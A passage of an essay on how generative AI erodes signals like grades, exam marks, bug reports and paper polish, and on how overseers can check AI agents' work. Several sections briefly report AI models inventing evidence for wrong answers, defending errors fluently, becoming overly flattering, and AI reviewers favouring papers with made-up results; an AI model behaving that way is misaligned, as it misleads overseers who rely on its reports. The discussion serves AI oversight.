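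*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear rise in grades at a public university in the Midwest. The researchers measured how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work. Their estimate depended on whether they assumed the pandemic's effects on grading had worn off by 2023, but they could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Chirikov's estimate, using a different measure of exposure, was 0.12, so the studies differ less on the size of the effect than on whether it matters. The Midwestern syllabus archive also lacks some large programmes, including business administration and computer science, whereas a third of Chirikov's courses were in business, mathematics or computing.

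Grades lose information when they stop distinguishing students who can do the work from those who can't. Higher grades can be just as informative as lower ones, because a reader who knows that every grade rose by ten points can subtract ten. To test whether grades had lost information, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues looked at how well students' test scores from before college predicted their grades. They found no sign that the link had weakened in courses with more unsupervised work. Instructors had been moving back towards supervised work since the pandemic, which may have kept grades informative.

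### The same students under supervision

A more direct test compares students' marks for unsupervised work with the same students' marks in supervised exams. The averages differed long before most students used chatbots. In *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), 221 students averaged 83% in online exams and 54% in supervised ones, although they reported little use of AI. For nine of the ten questions on one online exam, anyone could find a solution on the homework site Chegg within about a minute.

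In spring 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave his class at Brown University a take-home midterm, and the average was 96 out of 100. He then announced a supervised final. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final, and the other 59 averaged 49. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, three students who had scored 100 at home got zero on the final.

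A harder final or exam nerves would also have lowered the average, so the students' ranking is more revealing. If both exams measured the same ability, students who did better on the first should mostly have done better on the second. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation of about 0.6 between people's supervised and unsupervised scores. In Serrano's class the correlation was 0.06, so the midterm marks were almost useless for predicting marks on the final.

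Outside help with the midterm would explain this, but so would a final that tested different skills. Topaz and Bahl stress that no one can tell from the scores which students used AI, if any did. This is also a single class, which made the news because its marks were so extreme. Enrolment had risen from the usual 30 or so after Serrano announced the take-home format.

*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports the grades of 1,066 students who took a compulsory leadership course at a Norwegian university over five years. In each of the four years with a take-home exam, between about 3% and 6% failed. In 2025 the university switched to a supervised exam, and 18.4% failed. The share of A grades barely changed, so the switch mattered most for students near the pass mark.

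Ansari cites this as evidence that AI has weakened take-home marks. But few students failed in 2021 and 2022 either, before ChatGPT could have helped them, and the new exam barred books and notes as well as AI. The two kinds of exam clearly measure different things, but it's uncertain how much of the difference is due to AI.

### A misleading mark or a weaker student

When a chatbot does a student's homework, the mark becomes less informative, and the student may also learn less. A supervised exam makes marks informative again. It can also reveal that the student has learned less, but it can't make up for the lost learning.

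*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) measured how AI use affected homework and exam scores among 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county. It compared changes in the scores of students who started using AI with changes among students who never did. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher, and the time students spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

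A student who would have scored 70 on both the homework and the exam without AI scores about 83 on the homework and 56 on the exam with it. A teacher who saw only the homework would think the student had improved. About half of the 27-point gap between the two scores is lost learning, and the student would still lack that knowledge if the school stopped marking homework.

About 81% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and scored highly on it, which suggests that AI did most of it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little in the exams, and their earlier results had been no better than other users'. The harm therefore seems to come from skipping the work rather than from using AI itself.

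The students chose whether to use AI, so something else, such as losing interest in school, could have led to both AI use and lower exam scores. A fall of 20% within six months is also surprisingly large. But a randomised trial that Ansari cites found a similar effect. Among nearly 1,000 school students in Türkiye, unguided access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% and lowered scores in an unaided exam in the same session by about 17%. A version designed to tutor students raised practice scores even more, without the drop in exam scores.

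### An oral exam with an AI examiner

Universities have begun to move assessment back under supervision. Several degree programmes at Aarhus University are replacing take-home assignments with on-site and oral exams, according to Omnibus' *Artificial intelligence forces several degree programmes at Aarhus University to change exams*. But a three-hour exam is too short for writing a research paper or building an app. In Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), Chirikov warns that testing everything in exam rooms would narrow what universities teach and measure.

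One compromise is to let students do a project at home and then question them about it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe how they automated the questioning for a New York University course on managing AI products. Their students had been handing in thoughtful analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when asked in class. The exam went as follows:

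1. A voice agent confirmed the student's identity.
2. A second agent, which had a summary of the student's project, asked about its goals, data and design, and followed up on the answers.
3. A third agent discussed one of the case studies from the course.
4. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each marked the transcript on five criteria, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own.
5. Claude combined the results into a mark out of 20. In the second term, a rule sent exams with unusual disagreement to a person, which happened once in 37 exams.

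The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes each. Marking cost about $0.29 per exam in autumn and $0.96 in spring, on top of a $99 monthly subscription for the voice. Without the subscription, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with roughly $25 for two human examiners.

After reading one another's reasons, the three models gave identical marks on a criterion 74% of the time in the first term and 86% in the second, up from 29% and 49%. Consistent marks can still be wrong, and the models may partly have copied one another. As an informal comparison, the instructor also marked the first 36 exams. His marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, though he accepted most of the stricter marks once he had read the evidence for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not yet run a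 controlled study in which experts mark the transcripts blind, using criteria fixed in advance, so it is still unclear whether the exam is valid.

About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey thought the exam had tested their understanding. In the first term, 83% found it more stressful than a written exam. The agent often asked several questions at once, interrupted pauses with "Are you there?", and spoke in a professor's cloned voice, which students found aggressive. After the instructors changed the voice and made the agent ask several questions at once less often, the share who found the exam more stressful fell to 63%.

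Unlike a written exam, an oral exam can also be unfair because it rewards people who speak quickly. A student who stutters or thinks in a second language may understand a project perfectly and still get a low mark. In Dawson's terms, this makes the mark less valid, just as outside help does. Some students with anxiety, however, found being examined by the AI less stressful than an ordinary exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, a practice run and a written alternative.

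The exam was also not fully supervised. Students took it at home and filmed themselves, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they can't reliably stop a second AI system from feeding a student answers through an earpiece. An exam room would make this much harder, but students would lose the feature they praised most, the freedom to choose when to take the exam.

Ipeirotis told WSN, the university's student newspaper, that he encourages students to use AI and wanted them to engage with its output. A programming course described in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) similarly let students use AI but interviewed them about their code. Average exam scores were within 2.5% of those in earlier terms, with no reliable difference. The course changed its teaching at the same time, so the interviews may not be the reason scores held steady, but its students could use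 AI without the large losses seen in the Chinese schools.

### Work trials

In a work trial, an applicant does a sample of the job while the employer watches. Vaccari's model suggests that enough work trials could make cover letters unnecessary, but there is little evidence on how well they work now that applicants have AI. The closest evidence is a field experiment on job interviews by Jabarian and Henkel, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite. Across 70,000 applicants, interviews by a voice AI led to 12% more job offers than interviews by people, and retention was 16% to 18% higher. This suggests that employers could use AI to interview many more applicants. The experiment doesn't show how well a work trial predicts performance, because applicants mostly talk about work in an interview and the experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones.

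An employer also has to decide what the trial should measure. Ansari distinguishes tasks without AI, which show what people can do unaided, from tasks with AI, which show how good their work is with the tools. A company whose programmers all use AI agents may learn little from watching an applicant code without one. It could instead give the applicant an agent and an unfamiliar bug, and watch what they do when the agent's first fix fails.

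### Questioning an AI system

An oral exam works on students because doing a project and explaining it draw on much the same understanding. A student who can't explain why they chose a method probably didn't choose it. An overseer already knows that the AI agent did the work and wants to know whether the work is right. Questioning the agent may not show this, because an AI system can often defend a wrong result as fluently as a right one.

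The small models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval learned to do this by inventing evidence for their wrong answers. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà et al., 2025) reports similar faults in two OpenAI models from 2024. The researchers mixed the models' proofs in with students' take-home exams at ETH Zurich without telling the graders. The weaker model failed and the stronger one passed, but the graders found unjustified claims and misleading arguments in both models' work. Today's systems can prove far harder theorems, so they make fewer such mistakes, but an overseer can't expect an explanation to sound any worse when it contains one.

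Suppose an agent defends 95% of its right results convincingly, and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing defence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If the overseer gave a result an 80% chance of being right, a convincing defence should raise this only to 82%. An unconvincing defence should lower it to 57%, but the overseer would hear one only about 7% of the time.

Telling the agent it may be wrong has a similar weakness. Withdrawing the result is evidence of a mistake only if the agent withdraws wrong results more often than right ones, and an agent trained to please people may withdraw both.

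Questions are more useful when the answer gives the overseer something to check. For example, asking an agent which file a figure came from is better than asking why it trusts the figure, because the overseer can open the file and check the figure against it instead of relying on how well the agent argues.

### Fresh tasks and repeated runs

An AI system is in one respect much easier to examine than a student, because it can do fifty tasks in an afternoon and the same fifty again the next day. The nearest equivalent to a supervised exam is a set of new tasks that resemble the real work, have answers the overseer already knows, and can't have been in the system's training data. The instructors at ETH Zurich similarly checked that no ready-made solutions to their take-home exams were available online or in past problem sets, and had colleagues try the problems first.

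A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a very low error rate. If a system gets all 50 tasks right, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, since a system with that error rate has a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the overseer would need about 300 tasks without a mistake.

The tasks also have to require the same ability as the real work. This is hard to arrange because questions the overseer already has answers to may well be easier than the ones the system is there to answer. A company that tests its agent on last year's simple invoices learns little about how the agent will handle a disputed one.

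Even a perfect set of tasks measures only the system's average reliability. If the system is right 85% of the time, the overseer still doesn't know which of today's answers are wrong. Running the system several times on the same task, each time from a fresh start, can help identify them.

Suppose an overseer runs a system three times on each of 100 tasks. The system gives the right answer every time on 80 tasks and the same wrong answer every time on 10. On the other 10, its answers vary, and the first answer is right on five. With a single run, the overseer would have 15 wrong answers and not know which they were. With three runs, the overseer can investigate the 10 tasks where the answers differ and find five of the mistakes. The 10 consistent mistakes remain, so 80 of the 90 answers on which the runs agree are right, or 89%.

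Grading the same work repeatedly with one model can't expose its consistent mistakes, because every run repeats them. In the New York exams, Gemini marked more generously than Claude in both terms, and still did so after reading the stricter marks and the reasons for them. Running Gemini again and averaging its marks would not have removed that bias.

Repeated runs can reveal faults that are invisible in a single run. In the first term, the examining agent was told to pick one of eight case studies at random. It picked the one about the property company Zillow in six of the first seven exams. When the instructors removed that case, the agent picked one about predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams over two days. Each exam looked normal by itself, and asking the agent whether it had chosen at random would probably not have helped. The instructors saw the pattern only when they counted the choices,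 and the next term they used ordinary code to pick the case.

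## Reputation, fees and limits on submissions

A university can examine its students in person, but a journal or an open-source project can't do that with strangers who submit work online. It can, however, make senders give up or risk something again by charging a fee, limiting how much each person may submit, or giving more attention to people with good reputations to protect.

### What a fee can deter

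Suppose that an accepted paper is worth 1,000 to its author, and that reviewers accept half of good papers and 5% of bad ones. Submitting a bad paper is then worth 50 on average, so a fee of 100 turns it into an expected loss, while a good paper's author still expects to gain 400. If AI polish fools reviewers into accepting 40% of bad papers, submitting one is worth 400 before the fee, and a fee of 100 no longer deters it. The table shows the author's average gain from submitting one paper.

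| | Good paper | Bad paper, 5% accepted | Bad paper, 40% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 500 | 50 | 400 |
| Fee of 100 | 400 | −50 | 300 |
| Fee of 450 | 50 | −400 | −50 |
| Fee of 700, refunded on acceptance | 150 | −615 | −20 |

Once reviewers mistake polish for quality, the journal has to charge more than 400 to keep bad papers out, which leaves authors of good papers with very little. A refund helps because good papers earn it more often, but their authors then have to risk 700 for a 50% chance of getting it back. Fees work only if reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, because if they accepted both equally often, any fee that kept out one group would also keep out the other.

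The example also assumes that senders know how good their work is. In a talk reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the free data-transfer program curl, said that many people sincerely expect ChatGPT to find a security flaw if they ask it for one. Someone who wrongly thinks their work has a 50% chance will pay the 100, at least until they have lost it a few times.

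For 2026, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charges a new fee of $100 per submission under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) and uses some of the proceeds to reduce reviewers' registration fees. It waives the submission fee for "primary" papers, whose authors have no other submission there. The fee therefore falls on people who submit a lot, whether or not their papers are good. A student with one paper pays nothing, unless a co-author, such as a busy supervisor, has submitted another. The fee is also likely to be a greater burden for a researcher without a grant than for a rich laboratory.

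### Why curl's reports got worse and then better

curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in everything from phones to printers, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*. Its security team therefore has to take every report of a vulnerability seriously. From 2019 the project paid people who found one, and by the end the rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000. For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

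In 2025 that share fell below 5%. In May, one report described an attack in convincing detail and included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The supposedly flawed function didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the team had seven members and was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing a report usually involved several members and took hours to days.

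Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg also considered charging for reports, but decided against it because handling payments and disputes from around the world would be more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Those people might well be the first to stop reporting, since someone who reports a flaw as a favour earns nothing to cover the fee. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real one. At those prices, a reporter breaks even only if half their reports are real. If 15% of reports were confirmed, reporters would lose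 an average of $7 per report.

By April 2026, the confirmed rate was back at 15% to 16%, even though almost every report now showed signs of AI use (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

Ending the rewards can't fully explain the change in the reports curl received. If people who had sent junk for the money had stopped and nothing else had changed, curl would have received fewer reports and found about as many vulnerabilities as before. Instead it received about twice as many reports as in 2025. The team had been getting three or four reports a week and confirming fewer than 5% of them, or at most about one vulnerability every six weeks. It was now getting seven a week and confirming 15%, or about one vulnerability a week. Better AI tools can explain this sixfold increase because they can make people better at finding vulnerabilities. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and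 the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision about its own rewards can't explain.

Rewards don't fully explain the earlier surge in reports either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, but the number they received stayed roughly flat while curl's rose sharply. A listener at Stenberg's talk came from a project that had never paid anyone, yet its reports had risen by 600%.

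Ending the rewards may still have helped. On 4 February Stenberg thought that it had made little difference, but later that month he wrote that the flow of reports had dropped substantially. curl had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, which might also have caused the drop. When it moved back in March, still without rewards, the junk reports did not return. By then, though, better tools may have been turning some careless reporters into useful ones. The growth in real findings is almost certainly due to the tools, but it is unclear how much ending the rewards reduced the junk.

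If curl had managed to ban AI-assisted reports, it would have thrown out nearly all the real vulnerabilities that people reported that spring.

### Too many accurate reports

curl's trouble now is that it receives more accurate reports than it can handle. For about a week in October 2026 it received some ten a day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes all the key maintainers as overloaded, and announces that people should report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that others can help assess them.

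In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, the scanner far too often labelled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The 11% isn't directly comparable with April's figure, because curl had since become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Another 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, and the team postponed them until after its next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

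Reports like these cost far less to produce than to assess. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. That is about 9 cents per finding for the sender and $36 for the receiver.

AI systems can now also write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. Stenberg welcomes this in *ignore the slop* (2026) because writing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work. A reproducer is checkable evidence that the bug exists, but a person still has to decide whether the bug could realistically hurt anyone, and both AI systems and human reporters often get this wrong.

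Proposed code changes, known as pull requests, at first caused curl much less trouble than vulnerability reports. Each one has to pass 200 automatic jobs before anyone at curl spends time on it, whereas no program can determine whether a bug is a vulnerability. But the jobs can't determine whether a change is worth making or whether its sender understands it. By October, AI-assisted pull requests were rising steeply and their quality was uneven. Some came with long AI-generated explanations, and Stenberg suspects in the 24 October 2026 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that some senders didn't understand their own changes. curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at once.

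### Limits on pull requests

GitHub hosts the code of curl and millions of other projects. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests entirely, and in June it began letting them limit how many a person without permission to change the code directly can have open at once. Pull requests opened by that person's AI agents count toward the limit. GitHub reasons that a person with few slots has to choose their best work before a maintainer sees any of it.

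Limiting how many changes each person can have open can raise the share of careful work, even if nobody picks out their best work to send. Suppose 20 people each send a project one careful change, and five others each send 20 careless ones. Only 20 of the 120 changes, or 17%, are careful. If each person can have only two changes open at once, the careless senders can have ten in the queue, and two-thirds of the queue is careful work. This works only if careless people send more changes than careful people.

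Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop in the title or a label. They found 1,786 from 1,074 people. One person had sent 52, but the median was one, so a limit of two wouldn't have affected most of these senders.

The limit also applies only to pull requests that are open at the same time. Half of the flagged pull requests that maintainers rejected were closed within about six and a half hours. At that speed, someone allowed two open pull requests could send about seven a day, and faster rejections would let them send more. A project's limit doesn't stop people from sending changes to hundreds of other projects, a problem GitHub is still working on.

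Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two of those projects accounted for 42% of the flagged pull requests. The true number is higher, because many maintainers probably close bad work without labelling it. Size wouldn't have helped anyone spot the flagged pull requests, because the median one changed two files, the same as in an earlier study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools. Only 14% of senders disclosed AI use at the start. Projects merged fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 85% in the earlier study. This is mostly because Raskin and colleagues found them through maintainers' labels, and a maintainer who labels something slop is unlikely to accept it.

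### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv, which also punishes authors for fabricated references, introduced a stricter limit on 1 October 2026. Each person may now submit two papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

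Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon. Someone with more than two papers to submit therefore has a reason to hold back a weak one, since it would take a slot from a better one. The limit gives people with two or fewer papers no such reason.

Papers that a co-author submits don't count towards an author's limit. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns. Ten co-authors could submit 240 papers a year between them, while someone working alone could submit 24. The limit is therefore hardest on productive people without colleagues, only some of whom are cranks.

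arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, and one month is too short to judge the limit's effect, but submissions are still rising.

An overseer can limit an AI agent in a similar way, for instance by asking for the best two of ten drafts. Charging the agent a fee would be pointless, since the overseer would pay it. The limit saves reading time, but it raises the average quality of the drafts the overseer reads only if the agent can tell its good drafts from its bad ones.

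### Will names matter more?

People who can't judge the work can look at who sent it, as employers on Freelancer.com did when they turned to work histories. Ryan Briggs, quoted by Cunningham, predicts that AI will make a researcher's reputation matter more, at least for some years, because there will be too much to read and people will want shortcuts. He expects this to hurt junior researchers most. Cunningham points out that AI systems are becoming better at refereeing as well as writing. Better refereeing would make reputation matter less, since people with a perfect test of quality wouldn't need to know the author's name.

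The likelihood ratio shows when each would be right. Suppose a third of the editor's fifty manuscripts are by authors she knows, and 40% of these are good, compared with 10% of the rest. The table shows the chance that a manuscript is good if it is polished, or if it passes a strong test of the kind described earlier.

| What she has to go on | Known author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Polish before AI (ratio of 4) | 73% | 31% |
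| Polish after AI (ratio of 1.03) | 41% | 10% |
| A strong test (ratio of 49) | 97% | 84% |

When polish no longer indicates quality, a known author's manuscript is four times as likely to be good as an unknown author's, so an editor with time to read ten manuscripts would sensibly read only known authors, as Briggs predicts. With the strong test, she should also consider unknown authors who pass. The dispute is therefore about how soon good tests will arrive, and in which fields. Cunningham himself expects reputation to matter more for claims that can only be tested in the outside world, such as whether a treatment works.

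Open-source software offers some evidence for both sides. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 widely used projects and found that they accepted a smaller share of pull requests after 2025, with the sharpest drop among one-time contributors. Either newcomers' work got worse or maintainers trusted it less, and probably both. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers and bots cited the sender's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 94 pull requests. One bot's reasons included having a new account, which honest beginners also have.

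Newcomers have done well at curl. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 reports that the project had merged code from over 200 people so far that year, more than in any earlier year. Five of the 14 people with at least ten accepted changes that year were new. Stenberg thinks many of the newcomers had help from AI. Cunningham would predict this for a project with 200 automatic checks, but people at curl still review every change, and few projects test their code as thoroughly.

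GitHub plans to let projects lift the limit automatically for people with an older account or a previously accepted pull request. Both are weak signals if AI makes them easy to acquire. Anyone can open accounts and wait, or have an agent fix a few spelling mistakes to get a pull request accepted. A trusted account can also be hijacked. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explains that the mapping software project GRASS exempted nobody from its limit, partly to prevent a hijacked account from flooding it.

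### A track record for a model that won't last

A person's track record is useful because their abilities change slowly and they don't want to lose their reputation. An AI model may have only a few months to build a record before its developer replaces it. If an overseer checks ten of its answers a week for three months and all 130 are right, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation that required 300 tasks to show a rate below 1%. When a new model replaces it, the overseer doesn't know how much of the old record still applies. Even a model that keeps its name can change, as GPT-4o did when an update made it too flattering.

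An old track record can also make a new system look worse than it is. Anyone who judged AI-assisted reports to curl in April 2026 by their record in 2025 would have expected fewer than 5% to be real vulnerabilities, but the actual figure was three times that.

A track record lasts longer if it belongs to the people who run the model. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl has since published. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, says no other group or person has found as many and credits the skilled people behind the tools. Aisle can switch to a new model without rebuilding its track record from scratch, because its engineers can still catch the new model's mistakes and would lose curl's trust if they didn't.

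curl joined Anthropic's scanning programme for a similar reason. Anthropic had recently found a serious vulnerability in curl, as Stenberg explains in *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, so he thought the service was worth trying. As far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't disclose which model the scanner uses, so curl can keep a record only of the service. After the 45 mostly trivial findings, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if they stayed that minor.

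An overseer who uses a model directly has no such team and has to keep the record personally, separately for each version and kind of task. The old record is a reasonable first guess about a new version. The overseer can quickly check whether it still holds by rerunning a private set of old tasks with known answers, including the ones the previous version got wrong.

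## AI systems as checkers

Even if a system has a good record, someone still has to check its new answers, and AI systems could do much of that work. The hope is that AI will make checking as easy as writing, so that readers no longer need to rely on surface features. The editor could have an AI system read all fifty manuscripts closely instead of guessing from the prose which ten deserve her time.

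To check research reliably, an AI system has to find a manuscript's errors, judge it the same way however well it is written, and recognise whether the research was worth doing. The evidence that AI systems can do this is fairly good for finding errors, mixed for ignoring writing quality, and poor for judging whether the research was worthwhile.

### Planted errors in psychology papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The systems caught his first set of errors too easily, so he made them subtler, often by deleting text. He removed one paper's sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The table shows five of the eleven systems on his leaderboard. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools.

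| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Reviewing all fifty manuscripts would cost the editor $15, at $0.30 each. Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration. No system flagged that these were missing, although without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

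Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched a planted error. Some of the other 44 probably pointed out real faults in the original papers. If half of the 44 were wrong, the editor would have 22 false alarms to rule out for each manuscript, which could easily take longer than reading the manuscript.

He also checked only some of the planted errors and the matches by hand, and nobody knows whether real papers contain a similar mix of errors. But the main result doesn't seem to be limited to psychology. Litvak cites a study by Chenhao Tan's research group that planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best set-up caught 71.6% of them.

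### Reviews that discuss a figure without checking it

Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 31 manuscripts in which human reviewers had found a real contradiction between the text and a figure or table. According to the caption in one manuscript, a set-up took text as input, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. Six AI models reviewed the manuscripts without any hint that something was wrong.

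Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction, according to two AI graders. Even 3.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked 19 of the reviews the graders had accepted, and both agreed with the graders on only ten. The reviews mentioned the flawed figure only slightly more often than a sound one nearby (57.9% and 53.6%).

A reviewer's comment on a figure is also an effort-based signal. It used to suggest that the reviewer had compared the figure with the text, but a model can describe a figure fluently without making that comparison. An overseer who reads "Figure 3 clearly illustrates the pipeline" in an AI review therefore learns almost nothing about whether Figure 3 is right.

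In a second run, telling the models which figure to examine, but not that it was flawed, raised the share that identified the contradiction from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for contradictions didn't help. Letting the models choose which figures to check helped little, because their top three choices included the flawed one only 34% of the time.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because this dataset contains only contradictions that a human reviewer noticed. The test therefore can't show how many similar contradictions human reviewers miss.

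A more detailed instruction did help in Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Two older models with freely available weights caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the request specified what to compare, such as the numbers in the abstract with those in the results. Most of these errors contradicted something elsewhere in the text. Neither model reliably caught errors that only the figure could reveal, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. Newer models find many more errors, as Litvak's results show, but an overseer should still tell a checker exactly what to compare.

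### AI reviews against good human ones

King and Worthington compared AI and human reviews of 124 papers. The papers came from a service that pays experts to comment on drafts before researchers submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human experts' instructions and once with web search and instructions written for an AI system.

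For each paper, GPT-5.5 then listed the topics that mattered and judged which review was better. The list kept a review from losing points for not discussing figures when the paper had none. Former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion, by wide margins.

Some of this could be due to polish. For one measure, GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews without looking at the paper, so it couldn't tell whether a detailed criticism was correct. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply preferred AI prose. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. This check is the better evidence, because polish doesn't affect whether a claim is true. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources. This also suggests that false alarms may be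 less of a problem than Litvak's long lists of comments would imply, at least when a model writes one considered review.

The experts were asked to help authors improve a draft and not to focus on whether a journal should accept it. The study is therefore good evidence that AI gives useful feedback, but weaker evidence that it can decide which papers to trust. A review can also be better than another and still miss a fatal error. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision.

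They cite two other comparisons, with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know who had written each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

In the largest deployment so far, the AI conference AAAI-26 added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. At Litvak's $0.30 per paper, that many AI reviews would cost about $7,000. One person spending ten minutes on each AI review would need over 3,800 hours to read them all.

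### Whether AI reviewers reward style

If a checker gives higher scores to polished work, an editor who relies on its scores is still relying on polish. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 that an AI system wrote on the same topics. The AI system predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human papers. Three models then reviewed all the papers on a scale from 1 to 10, and a paper needed an average of 6 for acceptance.

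| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models gave higher scores to papers whose results were made up. To see whether people agreed, Li and colleagues showed the 15 pairs in which the models had most favoured the AI paper to people with graduate training in computer science. These readers chose the human paper in 56.7% of their 30 judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. That is too few judgments to show that people preferred the human papers, but the readers clearly didn't share the models' strong preference for the AI ones. People might agree with the models more often on ordinary pairs, since these 15 were the most extreme.

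Scores also rose when an AI model rewrote 40% of the text in the human papers without changing the content, from an average of 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is about as large as the gap between human and AI papers, so style could explain much of that gap. Some of the increase may be deserved if the papers became clearer, but 0.25 points is enough to get a borderline paper accepted.

The models also scored papers about failures and risks, such as audits for bias, 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. If an overseer has an AI system rank reports from other AI systems, a report that something doesn't work could similarly end up too low on the list.

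When an AI system revised a paper in response to an AI review, the paper's score tended to rise too. Li and colleagues looked at complaints that no longer came up when the models reviewed the revised papers. Of the 174 that rewriting could have fixed, the AI's revisions had dealt with 81 and left the other 93 unaddressed. An overseer who sends work back for correction should therefore ask the checker specifically about each earlier complaint, because its absence from a new review is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

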